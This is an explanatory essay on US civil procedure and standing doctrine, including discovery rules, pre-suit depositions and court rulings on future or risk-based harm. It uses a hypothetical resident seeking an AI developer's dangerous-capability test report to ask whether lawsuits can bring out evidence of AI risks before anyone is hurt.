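# Why lawsuits reveal company files only after someone is hurt, and what that means for AI risks that have not yet happened

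## How a lawsuit opens a company's files

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testify under oath. In the United States, it is one of the few procedures that let a private person read a company's internal records against the company's wishes. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers test their own models and hold most of the results. If a developer learns something alarming and doesn't disclose it, a lawsuit might bring out the evidence.

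The objection is that lawsuits would open a company's files too late. Before seeing those files, a plaintiff generally has to describe an injury, find a law that offers a remedy for it, and plausibly trace it to the defendant. Evidence of a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, or that has hurt everyone slightly, could therefore stay hidden until something goes badly wrong. Whether the objection is right depends first on the order of steps in a lawsuit.

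### From complaint to judgment

A federal civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and delivers a copy to the defendant. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses the complaint to describe the injury or loss she has suffered and how the defendant caused it, so the harm must have happened before she files. She must also show that the court has jurisdiction (the legal power to decide the case) and state the relief she wants.

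Relief is often money, but a court can also declare the parties' rights or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, a judge can issue a kind of injunction called a temporary restraining order in an emergency without notifying the other side, and it lasts at most 14 days. A plaintiff who wants to stop a harm before it occurs would ask for an injunction. These lawsuits are called preventive suits, and they start with a complaint like any other.

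The defendant usually has 21 days to answer. It can instead file a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case on the complaint alone. The judiciary's guide lists the usual grounds: the court has no authority over the case or the defendant, the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, the complaint fails to state a claim that the law recognises (a cognizable claim), or the plaintiff lacks standing. Standing is the right to bring a case in court, and in federal court it requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Under the plausibility standard, the alleged facts, if true, must also make it reasonable to infer that the defendant is liable. The plaintiff has to gather those facts on her own.

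If the complaint survives, the parties finish discovery, and either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no factual dispute requires a trial. At trial, the plaintiff must show that her account is more likely true than not. According to the same guide, the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, by a judge's order or a settlement. After a settlement, the evidence and the terms may remain unavailable to the public.

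### What a plaintiff can demand

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. They took effect in 1938 and were last amended in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The discovery rules are in Title V, which the University of Iowa reprints as *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*.

Each side must disclose, without being asked, only material that it may use to support its own case, so a company has no duty at this point to volunteer a damaging memo. The plaintiff has to ask for it, mainly through Rule 34. This rule lets a party demand to inspect, copy, test or sample documents, data and physical objects in the other side's possession, custody or control, and to enter land or buildings. The request must describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity", which is easier for someone who already has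 an idea of what exists. The company then has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and say whether it is holding anything back as a result.

Rule 30 covers depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. Each side can take ten without special permission, and a deposition can last no more than seven hours in one day. A plaintiff who does not know which employee to question can name the company itself and list the subjects. The company must then choose people to testify about everything it knows or can reasonably find out about those subjects. This is useful against a large AI developer, since an outsider would rarely know who ran a particular test.

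Courts can enforce these demands with penalties under Rule 37. If a company defies a discovery order, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proven, enter judgment for the other side or hold the company in contempt.

Rule 26(b)(1) limits what a party can obtain to nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a party's claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. Privileged matter includes things like confidential exchanges with a lawyer. Relevance ties the search to the claim in the complaint. A novelist who sues an AI developer for copying her books can ask how the company collected its training data. She would have a very hard time getting its tests of whether the model can help a hacker, even if the public wanted to read them, because they have no bearing on whether the company copied her books.

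A judge decides proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues at stake, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Several of these factors would favour a plaintiff with a serious claim about a catastrophic risk, since the stakes are high and the developer holds nearly all the evidence, but a judge weighs them only in a lawsuit that already exists.

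Evidence exchanged in discovery goes to the opposing party, and the public may never see it. According to the judiciary's guide, this evidence is not part of the trial record, and journalists have no right to attend depositions. Documents usually reach the public when somebody attaches them to a court filing or uses them at trial. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can also order that a trade secret or other confidential research not be revealed, or be revealed only in a specified way.

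### While a motion to dismiss is pending

Under Rule 26(d)(1), a party may not seek discovery from any source until the two sides have met to plan it. The rule exempts certain proceedings, and the parties can agree to start earlier or a judge can order it. Otherwise, the sides must meet as soon as practicable, and at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference. A plaintiff can deliver document requests before the meeting, once 21 days have passed since she served the complaint, but they count as served only when the meeting takes place, and the company then has 30 days to respond.

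Once the parties have conferred, a plaintiff can send discovery requests even if the judge has not yet ruled on a motion to dismiss. Nothing in Rules 26 to 37 automatically halts discovery when a defendant files such a motion. The defendant can, however, ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c). If it shows good cause, such as undue burden or expense, the judge can forbid or postpone the discovery.

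Whether a plaintiff sees any files before surviving a motion to dismiss therefore depends partly on the judge's discretion. If the judge lets discovery proceed, she may obtain some documents even if her case later fails, but if the judge postpones discovery and then dismisses the case, she sees none. A plaintiff with a weak complaint can hardly count on getting documents early, and dismissal ends her right to demand more.

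### Getting evidence before suing

Two procedures let a person question witnesses before filing a lawsuit, and at first sight either might solve the problem.

Federal Rule 27 preserves testimony that might otherwise be lost, for example because a witness is dying. The petitioner must show that she expects to be a party to a case that a federal court could hear but she cannot yet bring. She must also state the facts she wants to establish, why she wants to preserve the testimony, and what she expects each witness to say. The court orders the testimony taken if it is satisfied that preserving it may prevent a failure or delay of justice, and it can also order the production of documents.

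Having to state the expected substance of the testimony is awkward for anyone trying to find out what happened. LexPlug's *In re Petition of Ford*, a summary of a federal ruling, describes a petitioner who wanted to learn who had shot a person named Roberts, and why. She argued that she needed the facts to meet her duty to investigate before filing a complaint. Chief Judge Myron H. Thompson refused her request, reasoning that perpetuating testimony means keeping it from being lost, while she wanted to uncover something new. Federal judges have disagreed on this point, and he rejected the reasoning of courts that had allowed petitions like hers.

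*Proposed Amendment to Rule 27(c)* (Parness, 2020) asked the federal rules committee to widen the rule by adding actions for "presuit information preservation" to its last paragraph. The 2026 text in the University of Iowa collection does not contain the addition. The proposal concerned a gap in the federal rules. Rule 37 lets a judge act against a party that loses electronic records it should have kept "in the anticipation or conduct of litigation". If nobody expects a lawsuit, that provision gives a company no reason to keep an old test result, although other laws might.

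Texas Rule 202 goes further than the federal rules because it allows a deposition to investigate a potential claim or suit, as well as to preserve testimony. The petitioner must describe the subject of the anticipated case, if there is one, and her interest in it. For an investigation, the judge must find that the likely benefit outweighs the burden or expense. In *In re John Doe a/k/a "Trooper"* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court called this the broadest authority in the country for discovery before a suit. The rule descends from an 1848 statute on preserving testimony and a 1923 statute that revived an old English device for extracting facts from an opponent. *Ask Questions First, Sue Later*, a paper on the rule for practising lawyers, cites an estimate of 4,000 to 4,500 Rule 202 depositions across the state between 1999 and 2004.

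Texas courts have nonetheless refused to treat the rule as a general power to inspect. The "Trooper" of the 2014 case was an anonymous blogger who had insulted a software company and its chief executive. The company wanted to question Google, which hosted the blog, to learn his name. By five votes to four, the court held that a Texas judge could not order this without jurisdiction over the blogger. Otherwise, Hecht wrote, people anywhere could use a Texas court "to investigate anyone else in the world". The law firm Sidley describes the New York and Illinois rules as narrower than the Texas one and mainly useful for identifying whom to sue.

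A second case matters more for risks that have not yet happened. A Texas cancer centre was about to close William Bornmann's laboratory, and he suspected that the centre's president would later leave his name off a patent application, costing him royalties. A trial judge allowed him three hours of depositions. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that order in *In re Ronald DePinho and Andrew Dennis* (2016). Nobody had filed a patent application, and Bornmann's own lawyer had conceded that the claim was not ripe, meaning that its facts had not developed far enough for a court to act. The court distinguished potential claims, which rest on events that have already caused some injury, from potential future events, which may never occur. A petitioner cannot use Rule 202 to get what a judge would deny her in the lawsuit itself.

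Public officials have no automatic right to a deposition before suing either. In the *CCRGV Majority Opinion* (2025), a Texas appeals court rejected two arguments from the state attorney general, who wanted a deposition while considering a suit to revoke a corporation's charter. He argued that he was entitled to it as a matter of law and, failing that, under the ordinary standards of Rule 202.

Rule 202 provides for depositions, but in *In re Pickrell* (2017) a Texas appeals court held that it does not authorise discovery of documents before a suit. *Ask Questions First, Sue Later* argues instead that a petitioner can obtain documents along with the deposition through another Texas rule. The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to read a test report and would learn little from questioning the engineer who wrote it.

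### Realized, imminent, unrealized and diffuse harm

A realized harm has already happened to someone, as when attackers shut down a town's pumps and a resident falls ill from untreated water. An imminent harm has not happened yet but is close and probable enough for a court to treat it much like a realized one, as when a group able to shut down the pumps announces that it will do so on Friday. The Texas court in Bornmann's case drew a similar line when it asked whether an injury "has occurred or is likely to occur", rather than being contingent or remote.

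An unrealized risk is a danger that someone has created but that has not yet injured anyone. It may be imminent or years away, and much of the dispute in court is about which. Diffuse harm is damage shared by many people, whether it has already happened or is still to come. If every household in the country pays two dollars more for water because utilities need better defences, the total is large, but no single household has a claim worth a lawyer's time.

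### A resident and a water utility

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it could help someone disable a water utility. Staff write a report on the result and keep it in the company's files. Nobody has used the model to attack a utility, and nobody has been hurt. A resident who depends on a water utility hears about the test from a former employee and wants to read the report.

The routes that avoid a lawsuit look poor. Under Rule 27 she would have to describe testimony that is in danger of being lost, and her aim is to find something out. Under Texas Rule 202 she would need a Texas court with jurisdiction over the developer, a claim that does not depend on a future attack, and a judge who disagrees with *Pickrell* about documents. So she files a complaint in federal court. She would then meet these threshold requirements, meaning conditions that she must satisfy before discovery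 opens, in roughly this order:

1. The court must have power over the case and over the developer. Her claim must arise under federal law, for instance, or be against a company from another state with more than $75,000 at stake.
2. If she has accepted the developer's terms of use, they must not send her dispute to a private arbitrator.
3. She must have standing, which means an injury of her own, already suffered or imminent, that the developer caused and the court can remedy.
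4. She must have a cognizable claim: some existing law must make what the developer did, or failed to do, a wrong for which she can sue.
5. Her complaint must contain enough facts to make the developer's liability plausible, and she must write it without having read the report.
6. The parties must have conferred under Rule 26(f), and the judge must not have postponed discovery while the motion to dismiss is pending.

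Even then, the report must be relevant to her claim, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged. The developer would probably call it confidential research and ask for a protective order, so she might be able to read it but not show it to her neighbours.

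## Court rulings on who may sue over a harm that has not happened

The resident who wants to read the developer's test report depends on a water utility that nobody has attacked. If she sues in federal court, the developer will probably argue first that she lacks standing because nothing has happened to her yet. Courts do not always accept this argument. Federal judges have long heard suits over future harm, but they disagree about how likely and how soon the harm must be. The Supreme Court ruled on standing again in January, April and August 2026.

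### What a plaintiff has to show

Article III of the US Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as a limit on who may sue. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gave the three elements of standing their modern wording. The plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, personal, and "actual or imminent" rather than hypothetical. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant, not to the independent action of someone who is not before the court. A ruling in the plaintiff's favour must be likely to remedy the injury.

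Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, challenged a rule that excused federal agencies from checking whether their projects abroad would endanger threatened species. Two of its members swore that they had travelled to study such animals and meant to go back, but they had no definite plans. The Supreme Court held that an intention to return some day did not make their injury imminent. The Endangered Species Act allowed any person to sue to enforce it, but the Court held that Congress cannot open the federal courts to people who have no concrete injury of their own. A federal law allowing any citizen to sue over an unsafe AI model would therefore not be enough to let someone without such an injury sue in federal court.

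Under Scalia's opinion, general allegations of injury may be enough at the start of a case. The plaintiff needs sworn statements or other evidence only later, when the defendant asks for summary judgment. Scalia also relaxed the test for people who have a procedural right under a statute. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam, but not someone at the other end of the country, can sue over a missing environmental study, even if the dam is years from completion and the study might not change the decision. If Congress required a federal agency to study AI models before approving them, this exception might help the people nearest the danger, though with a chatbot it is hard to say who those people are.

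### How likely and how soon

The Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the most difficult precedent for anyone suing over a hidden danger. A 2008 law had made it easier for the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke to likely targets sued for an injunction the day the law was enacted. Because the programme was secret, they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

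The Court held, five to four, that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and rejected the appeals court's test of an "objectively reasonable likelihood". For the plaintiffs to be harmed, he wrote, the government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other surveillance powers, get approval from a special court, intercept the contacts' communications, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations while doing so.

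A chain like this quickly becomes improbable. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The majority did not estimate any probabilities. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense tells people to expect.

During oral argument, somebody suggested that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito called this "puzzling". He wrote that the plaintiffs had to prove their standing, and the government did not have to disprove it by revealing its surveillance priorities. Otherwise, he added, a terrorist could file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance. The plaintiffs also argued that if they could not sue, the law would escape meaningful review. The Supreme Court answered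 that a lack of other possible plaintiffs is not a reason to find standing, and that the law could be reviewed in other ways.

This seriously weakens the idea that lawsuits will bring out evidence of AI risks that have not yet caused harm. The resident may have to show that the danger is close before she can demand the test report, but she needs the report to show it.

Plaintiffs have sometimes overcome this obstacle. A few months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden leaked a secret order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over call records. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, had standing to challenge that programme, which was separate from the one in *Clapper*. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, survived a motion to dismiss in 2017 in its challenge to surveillance under the 2008 law. The trial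 judge then allowed limited discovery on whether the government had intercepted its traffic, but the government invoked state secrets and the suit eventually failed. A private developer has no state-secrets privilege of its own, so limited discovery might help the resident more than it helped Wikimedia, though she would still have to persuade a judge to allow it.

Alito was also less strict in a footnote, where he acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. He cited *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which farmers growing conventional alfalfa feared that pollen from genetically engineered plants would contaminate their crop. Growers were already planting the engineered seed in all the major seed-producing areas, and the bees that pollinate alfalfa have a range of at least two to ten miles. The farmers had evidence for each step toward contamination,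 and none of the steps required a stranger to act maliciously.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a unanimous Court said that a future injury can be enough to sue over if it is certainly impending or if there is a substantial risk that it will occur. An anti-abortion group wanted to criticise politicians who had voted for the Affordable Care Act, but Ohio made certain false campaign statements a crime. The threat of enforcement was credible because a state panel had already found probable cause that the group had broken the law with a similar statement. The Court has not said what percentage makes a risk substantial.

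### Injunctions and damages

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website over a profile that wrongly described him as married, employed and well off. A federal statute gave him a right to sue, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had not properly considered whether the errors caused a concrete harm. The justices said that a wrong postcode would hardly hurt anyone, but that a real risk of harm can sometimes count as a concrete harm.

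Five years later, the Court applied this to a class of 8,185 people in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked them as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. According to the Federalist Society, TransUnion had given third parties the reports of only 1,853 of them, and these people had standing. The other 6,332 did not. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) gives two reasons. The closest traditional wrong was defamation, which requires publication, and TransUnion had not sent these people's reports to anyone. The risk that it would do so later could not support a suit for damages.

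According to the summary of the ruling that the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces, the Court accepts that a risk can support an injunction if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", because an injunction can prevent the harm. Damages compensate for a loss, and someone who escaped the danger may not have suffered one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was in danger, but she ordinarily could not sue for money.

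Exposure to a risk can cause a separate harm, such as when someone spends money to protect herself or is distressed to learn of it. The Court found no evidence of such harm among the 6,332 and left open whether distress would be enough. Four justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that, historically, people could sue over the violation of a private legal right alone.

Appeals courts have often applied these rules to data breaches, where a hacker steals a company's records and customers sue before anyone has misused their data. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, allowed such a suit against the retailer Neiman Marcus because thieves presumably steal card numbers to use them. The D.C. Circuit allowed a similar suit against the health insurer CareFirst in 2017. In 2011 the Third Circuit had rejected a suit over a payroll company's breach, and in 2021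 the Eleventh Circuit rejected one over stolen restaurant card data, partly because the customer had already cancelled his cards.

Since *TransUnion*, litigants in damages suits have argued largely about whether the plaintiff has suffered anything besides the risk. In 2022 the Third Circuit allowed a suit after a gang had posted stolen records on the dark web, reasoning that a substantial risk of identity theft together with present distress or expense was enough. In 2023 the Second Circuit held that exposing a former employee's Social Security number was a concrete harm in itself, similar to publicising private facts.

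In data breach cases, plaintiffs tend to do better when someone deliberately stole the data than when, for example, a laptop holding it went missing. By analogy, a resident might have a stronger case if a hostile group stole a dangerous model than if a developer released it to customers, because someone with bad intentions would already have the means to hurt her.

Judge Colleen McMahon applied *TransUnion* to a suit against an AI company in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024). The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. McMahon dismissed the suit. The publishers could not get damages because they had not shown that the removal caused them a concrete harm, such as ChatGPT giving users copies of the articles without that information. They also could not get an injunction, because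 she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles, given how much other text it had learned from. Judges in the same New York court disagree on this issue, as Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept pursue a similar claim against OpenAI.

### Fear, expense and other people's choices

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a unanimous Court held that doctors who opposed abortion had no standing to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, but argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications, against their consciences and at some cost. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already allowed doctors to refuse on grounds of conscience, and that the link between the relaxed rules and any particular doctor's costs was too weak. If such a link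 were enough, the Court reasoned, an emergency doctor could sue over a higher speed limit. The Court also held that medical associations could not create standing by spending their own money to oppose the agency.

In August 2026, the Court took a similar view of spending by states. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to compile lists of citizens for use in elections and to propose new rules for postal ballots. A group of states said they already had to plan for the consequences. The Supreme Court (2026) objected to "stacking hypothetical on hypothetical" and put the lower court's injunction on hold. Under the opinion in LAW.co's *Trump v. California* (2026), spending money to guard against a speculative threat is not an injury, even if the spending is reasonable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the threat of investigation and prosecution was concrete enough for the states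 to sue at once.

The order decided only that the government was likely to win on appeal, but a water utility that hires security staff out of alarm at a new AI model would face the same objection. It could cite *Monsanto*, where the farmers' costs counted as an injury because the risk was already substantial. The utility would then need evidence about the model to show such a risk, as the resident does.

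A week later, in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a challenge to the new White House ballroom. Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian, said that its size would spoil a view she regularly enjoyed. By five votes to four, the Court held that she probably lacked standing, because distaste is not a concrete injury and neither expertise nor strength of feeling makes it one. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, writing that the Court's precedents let a person sue over losing the chance to see a crocodile and that he could not see why the White House should be different. Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) agrees with him that the majority misapplied *Lujan*. The majority's reasoning suggests that an AI safety researcher cannot sue simply because she understands a danger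 better than other people and is more upset about it. She would have to show that the danger threatens her.

According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Court ruled in April 2026 that a religious nonprofit had standing to contest a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general for information about its donors, because the demand itself was a present injury to its freedom of association. An AI developer could not assume that this reasoning would apply to demands for its test results. Still, an organisation that wants to keep its records private may find it easier to show an injury than an outsider who wants to read them.

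The federal government has also lost for lack of standing. On 28 April 2025, Hawaii announced that it would sue fossil fuel companies, and two days later the United States asked a federal court to stop the suit. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) dismissed the federal government's case. To find an injury, the judge would have had to predict what claims Hawaii would bring, that Hawaii would win, and that the companies would react in a way that damaged national commerce or energy policy.

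Hawaii sued the companies on 1 May, the day after the United States filed its complaint. The judge held that this came too late to count, because standing depends on the facts at the time of filing. Hawaii's suit would not have helped anyway, because the United States had predicted a suit to regulate greenhouse gases and Hawaii sued over deceptive marketing. The judge offered the United States a chance to amend its complaint, and it declined. The timing rule could also matter to the resident. A near miss the day after she filed would not support her original complaint, so she might have to amend it or start again.

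### Small probabilities

Judges have occasionally allowed lawsuits over a very small risk. The best-known example is *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 D.C. Circuit decision. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. An industry group supporting the agency estimated each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop it and held that this was enough for standing. NRDC lost the case on other grounds.

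The Supreme Court was less receptive to a statistical argument in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). The Forest Service had exempted small projects, such as the sale of fire-damaged timber, from public notice and comment. Environmental groups had a member who regularly visited one affected forest, but they settled their dispute over that site. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, required the groups to identify a member whom a particular project would harm. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that with hundreds of thousands of members and many projects to come, some member was bound to be harmed.

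*Summers* does not necessarily contradict *NRDC v. EPA*. Everyone lives under the ozone layer, so NRDC could name any of its members as a person at risk. A Sierra Club member who never visits a given forest, however, loses nothing when the government sells that forest's timber. An AI danger to the whole population would be closer to the ozone case in this respect, since a resident who sued could name herself as a person at risk.

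The D.C. Circuit has not treated 1 in 200,000 as a general threshold, though. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warnings, then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff needs both a substantially increased risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk might meet the first condition but not the second.

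### A 2% chance of ten million deaths

Suppose the resident has good evidence that a developer's new model has a 2% chance of causing an event that kills 10 million of the 330 million people in the United States, and that everyone is equally exposed. Her chance of dying in it is 2% × 10/330, or about 1 in 1,650. This is roughly 120 times the risk in *NRDC v. EPA*, and the harm is death instead of treatable cancer. She would have an easy case if courts considered only the risk per person.

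A judge might still see the two risks differently in a case brought by a group with half a million members. At 1 in 200,000, the pesticide would cause two or three cancers in the group on average, and if the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is about 92%. At 1 in 1,650, the AI model would cause about 300 deaths on average, but there is a 98% chance that the event never happens and a 2% chance that it kills about 15,000 members. A judge who considers the average number of deaths would be more worried by the AI model, while one who considers whether any member will probably be hurt would be more worried by the pesticide.

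Sand's *Standing Uncertainty* favours a test based on expected value, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, and cites the "substantial risk" footnote in *Clapper* as support. Under this test, the resident would have a strong case for standing. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million in 2023, so a 1 in 1,650 chance of death comes to about $8,000 per person, or $2.6 trillion for the country. But the Supreme Court's majorities have mostly written about how likely and how imminent a harm is, and have not said that a larger harm can make up for a lower probability.

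The developer could also object that the whole country shares the risk. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Supreme Court allowed candidates for office to challenge Illinois's rules on counting ballots, and repeated that a plaintiff's injury must be distinct from one the general public suffers. I think this objection is less damaging to the resident's case than it first appears.

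Death is a concrete and personal harm. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court wrote that a concrete harm can give someone standing to sue even if many people share it, and gave a mass tort as an example. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), it let a state sue over the government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, although climate change affects everyone. But the state was losing its own coastal land, and the majority gave weight to its position as a state.

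The chain of events is a bigger obstacle. For the resident's water supply to fail, an attacker would have to obtain the model, get past its safeguards, choose her utility, succeed, and cause damage that reached her. Several of these steps depend on decisions by strangers, which the majority in *Clapper* was reluctant to predict. Her case would be stronger if the danger came from the model acting on its own, because the harm would not depend on a criminal's choices. But she would then have to show how the model could cause the failure. A man who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, lost in 2010 because he could not show a credible threat.

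She would also need a good source for the 2%. NRDC relied on established models of how ozone loss leads to skin cancer. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so her figure would come from expert judgment, and the developer would find experts who give a lower figure.

She must also show that a court order would provide redress. If other companies are building similar models, stopping this one may not remove much of the danger. If an injunction cut the chance of the event from 2% to 1.5%, for example, her own risk would fall from 1 in 1,650 to 1 in 2,200. She could argue that this reduction is enough, because the majority in *Massachusetts v. EPA* accepted that a court order can provide redress even if it only slows or reduces a harm. That argument would fail if other companies' models would cause the same event anyway.

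Congress could make some suits over future harm easier to bring by giving the public a right to see safety tests. In *Akins*, voters had standing because they could not get information that a statute, as they read it, required a political group to disclose. Bloomberg Law's *Will Public Information Suits Clean Up Standing Mess?* (2026) reports that courts are still unsure how *TransUnion* applies to such suits, and that the Supreme Court passed up a chance to clarify this in March 2026.

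### State courts

Article III does not bind state courts, even when they decide questions of federal law, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Each state has its own rule on who may sue. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that a plaintiff whose legal right has been violated does not need to show a further injury. Texas courts apply a test much like the federal one.

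Ernesto Limon, a job applicant, sued the Circle K chain over the way it had obtained permission for a background check. A federal court found that he had no concrete injury, so he filed again in state court. California's constitution lacks the "case or controversy" clause on which the federal injury requirement rests, but in 2022 a California appeals court ruled against him because state law also required a concrete injury.

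A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it there. The defendant must then show that the federal court has jurisdiction, which includes showing that the plaintiff has standing. If the plaintiff lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a car park operator removed a suit over the card details on its receipts and then asked the federal court to dismiss it for lack of standing. The Seventh Circuit ordered the case back to state court.

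In his *TransUnion* dissent, Thomas suggested that the company's victory might be hollow because consumers could take the same claims to state courts. But Congress directed claims like Raw Story's to the federal district courts, so the publishers could not simply refile in state court.

The resident probably could, since she would most likely sue under state law for negligence or public nuisance. In a state with a lenient standing rule, the developer would then have to argue that the law does not recognize her claim. Negligence normally requires an injury too, so she would have to persuade the judge that being in danger counts as an injury.

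## Court rulings on whether being put at risk is an injury

Even in a state court that will hear her, the resident needs a claim the law recognizes, and negligence is the obvious choice. According to Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship, negligence has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and harm. If she alleges only that the model has put her in danger, she has not alleged harm, and the judge can dismiss her complaint however careless the developer was.

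Under strict liability rules, a plaintiff may not have to prove carelessness when she sues over a defective product or an activity the law treats as abnormally dangerous, but she normally still has to prove an injury.

### Why negligence law waits for harm

Criminal law punishes some failed attempts, but Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) argue in *Unrealized Torts* that tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, has no equivalent. They acknowledge that this is hard to explain if tort law exists to deter carelessness. Two drivers who speed past a school are equally careless even if only one hits a child, so a rule meant to slow drivers down would hold both liable.

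Their explanation is that tort law lets people hold those who wrong them to account. The duty in negligence is to take care not to injure people. Someone merely at higher risk has not yet suffered that wrong, and they think calling the risk a harm does not help her.

*Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) argues that people exposed to an unreasonable risk should be able to sue for negligence without proving harm, partly because this would deter carelessness and prevent injuries. A plaintiff without a loss would need a remedy other than compensation, such as an injunction or nominal damages (a token sum, often one dollar). According to *Standing, Legal Injury Without Harm, and the Public/Private Divide* (Goldstein, 2017), people could historically get at least nominal damages for the violation of a legal right, and still can for many traditional private rights. For example, a landowner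 can sue a neighbour for walking across her lawn even if he did not damage it.

If courts extended this to negligence, the effect on discovery might be greater than the effect on damages. A plaintiff with a one-dollar claim can demand documents under the same rule as a plaintiff with a million-dollar claim, though a judge would consider the small sum when deciding what is proportional. But nearly everybody could sue, since a speeding driver endangers everyone he passes, and judges would need some way to separate serious risks from ordinary ones.

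### Whether a risk is itself a harm

A plaintiff could instead accept the harm requirement and argue that being in danger is itself a harm. *Is risk a harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) defends this view. Finkelstein thinks that a driver who races down a street where children are playing and a doctor who operates while drunk harm the people they endanger even if nothing goes wrong. She adds that this does not settle whether they should be liable.

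The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not the Perry of *Negligence Without Harm*) disagrees. According to the student law journal *LEX LOCI 2013*, his argument relies on the idea that in a deterministic world, someone with full information would know in advance whom an exposure will hurt. Suppose a chemical in the water causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and one person in fifty has it. A doctor who has not tested a woman for the gene tells her she has a 2% risk. If she lacks the gene, the chemical was never going to hurt her and she has lost nothing. If she has the gene, her harm is the cancer. On this view, the 2% risk is not a separate harm in either case.

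Finkelstein replies that this argument assumes the law can compensate only for final outcomes, which is the point in dispute. Before taking the test, the woman would sensibly pay to avoid the water. This is some evidence for Finkelstein's view, though people also pay to avoid things that turn out to be harmless.

Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that deliberately imposing a risk on people who have not consented can harm them by denying their moral status. Heinzerling and Hoffman (2001), in *Tortious Toxics*, appeal to a similar idea of dignity and autonomy in proposing a new tort for people exposed to toxic substances who are not yet ill. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022), answers that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests, although imposing it may still be wrong. A developer that released a model after reading an alarming test report would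 come closest to deliberately imposing a risk in Placani's sense, but it could say that it accepted the risk as a side effect and did not intend it.

A plaintiff could win this argument and still lose her case, as residents of a New Jersey township found.

### People exposed to toxic substances who are not ill

Jackson Township opened a landfill in 1972 and failed to monitor the liquid waste dumped there. Chemicals leaked into the groundwater. In November 1978 the local health board told nearby residents not to drink from their wells, and by then some had been drinking the water for up to six years. Four of the twelve chemicals found in the wells were known to cause cancer. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1987, 339 residents sought damages from the township, none of them for an existing illness. The jury awarded about $15.9 million, nearly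 all of it for three kinds of loss.

| Claim | Jury's award | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Living for 20 months without running water | $5,396,940 | Upheld |
| Emotional distress | $2,056,480 | Refused, because a state statute barred such damages against public bodies |
| Future medical examinations | $8,204,500 | Upheld, after an appeals court had refused it |
| Higher risk of disease | None, because the trial judge had dismissed the claim | Dismissal upheld |

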